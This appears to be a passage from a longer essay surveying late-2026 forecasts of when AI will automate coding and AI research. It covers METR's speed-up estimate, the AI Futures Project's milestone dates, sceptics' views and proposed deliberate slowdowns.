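METR's report was the most influential source for the new forecasts that the AI Futures Project published five days later. These forecasts cover three main milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR. The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

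*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August their medians were November 2027 and January 2030, more than two years apart even though they had built the model together. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

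One of their methods in August was to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were twice as fast with AI as without it, that the extra speed (the part above 1) doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

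or until May 2028. The starting value is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as fast, while a METR study measured a gain of only 4 to 20%, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. (Taking 80% of a doubling gives about the same answer, since $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$.) They then used several methods to estimate when the SAR would arrive:

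| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July to December 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
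| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group concluded that the SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In both forecasts, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development by much.

The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of them rely on data from the same company. If Anthropic's employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or its index exaggerates recent progress, more than one date in the table will be too early. The date from Davidson's model also depends on the assumption that software improvements can keep producing further improvements without more chips.

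### What the model had expected

In August, less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Something unlikely happened, the model was wrong, or the 1.7 figure is too high.

Someone who fully trusted the model should have doubted the new number. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 60% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't. Starting from 4%, the probability that it is real rises only to

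$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.6}{0.04 \times 0.6 + 0.96 \times 0.1} = 20\%.$$

The forecasters were much more confident in METR's estimate than that, so they must have concluded that their model was wrong. They looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion about what it was.

This makes the last row of the table hard to interpret. Fewer than 4% of the model's simulated futures match the November estimate, and the February 2027 date comes from those few, in which several things happened to go unusually fast. If the real cause of the acceleration is something the model leaves out, there is no particular reason to expect the following year to resemble them. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because the speed-up was then growing more slowly than in most futures that matched November alone.

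The speed of AI progress rose from 1.2 times the old rate in May to 1.7 times in November, so the part above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7. If that part keeps multiplying by 3.5 every six months, the speed will reach 9.6 times the old rate in November 2027, and the year will bring 4.1 years of progress at the old rate. If it grows by 0.5 every six months, the speed will reach 2.7 and the year will bring 2.2 years of progress. If the speed stays at 1.7, the year will bring 1.7 years of progress. A forecast of superintelligence within a year therefore needs an assumption about how the speed will change, in addition to the speed that METR measured. Cotra similarly says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds".

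Forecasts also depend on how the milestone is defined. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that when the median forecast is only a few years away, changing the definition can easily double or triple that time. She considers AI research fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. At a much earlier milestone, "adequacy", AI could make some progress without people, however slowly, but the company could still depend heavily on its human researchers.

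### Christiano and the sceptics

Paul Christiano has long argued for a gradual takeoff, but in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview from 16 November, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies keep going as they are. He put the risk of AI taking over within that year closer to 10% than 1%. He runs the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but was speaking for himself.

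A one in three chance still means superintelligence probably won't arrive within the year. If the annual chance stayed the same, the cumulative chance would pass 50% after about 20 months, in mid-2028. The survey medians implied a wait of 13 to 23 years after human-level AI arrives.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that the SAR arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks it would quickly lead to TED-AI, because a company could use it to build better AIs. He also notes that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date dramatically.

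The AI researcher Ege Erdil is more doubtful. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Their probabilities differ less than their headline dates. Both men think even the lower probability is high enough to require serious planning.

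Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay from November 2026. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Feedback might make AI extremely good at whatever it can practise and check, but much less good at choosing a head teacher or settling a border dispute. METR's estimate can't rule this out because it covers only well-specified tasks.

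They also argue that how quickly AI changes the world will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. This could be true even if takeoff is fast by the usual definition, because a superintelligence might design a better battery in an afternoon but still have to wait for people to build the factory. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. She suggests measuring takeoff by how many times faster fields such as batteries and robotics progress once AI can do all their intellectual work.

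### If companies slow down on purpose

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project and Christiano describe what would happen without a deliberate slowdown, so they aren't complete forecasts of what will happen. Suppose the SAR has a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if companies or governments do. If a slowdown has a 40% chance of happening, the overall probability is

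$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 34\%.$$

Some company leaders have proposed such measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a law that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing their safeguards are good enough. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

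A fixed wait would have little effect at first and a very large one later. In the first row of the simple model, where each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the first ten doublings take 54 months and the next ten take less than six. If every doubling counted as a much stronger model and required a wait of two and a half months, the first ten would take 76 months and the next ten would take 31. Progress could then never exceed one doubling every two and a half months, however good the AI researchers became.

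### A ten-year-old among AI researchers

A machine that performs like a ten-year-old can't do AI research, so it would not start this feedback by itself. In the model, it contributes nothing to the research, however many copies its owners make. If people were the only researchers, further progress towards superintelligence would depend on them, as progress in chess programs did for several decades. The feedback would begin only once the machine, or a successor built from it, was good enough to help with the research.

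But a developmental AI that reached this level in 2035 might not depend on human researchers. Suppose it would take people 20 years to turn it into a superintelligence, and other AIs can do 90% of the work ten times as fast. The remaining 10%, perhaps long experiments, has to happen at normal speed. The whole job then takes

$$20 \times \left(0.1 + \frac{0.9}{10}\right) = 3.8 \text{ years}.$$

If the other AIs were no help with research, it would take the full 20 years. The same ten-year-old-equivalent AI could therefore be about four or about 20 years from superintelligence, and testing the AI itself would not show which.

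Companies might also have more valuable work for their AI researchers than raising a childlike machine. They would have good reason to study it, though, if it could learn from experience in a way their own models couldn't. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but thinks that poor learning abilities make today's models less productive. AI researchers could build the childlike machine's way of learning into a language model, as Greenblatt expects developers to do. The resulting system might become superintelligent while the original machine was still at the level of a ten-year-old.
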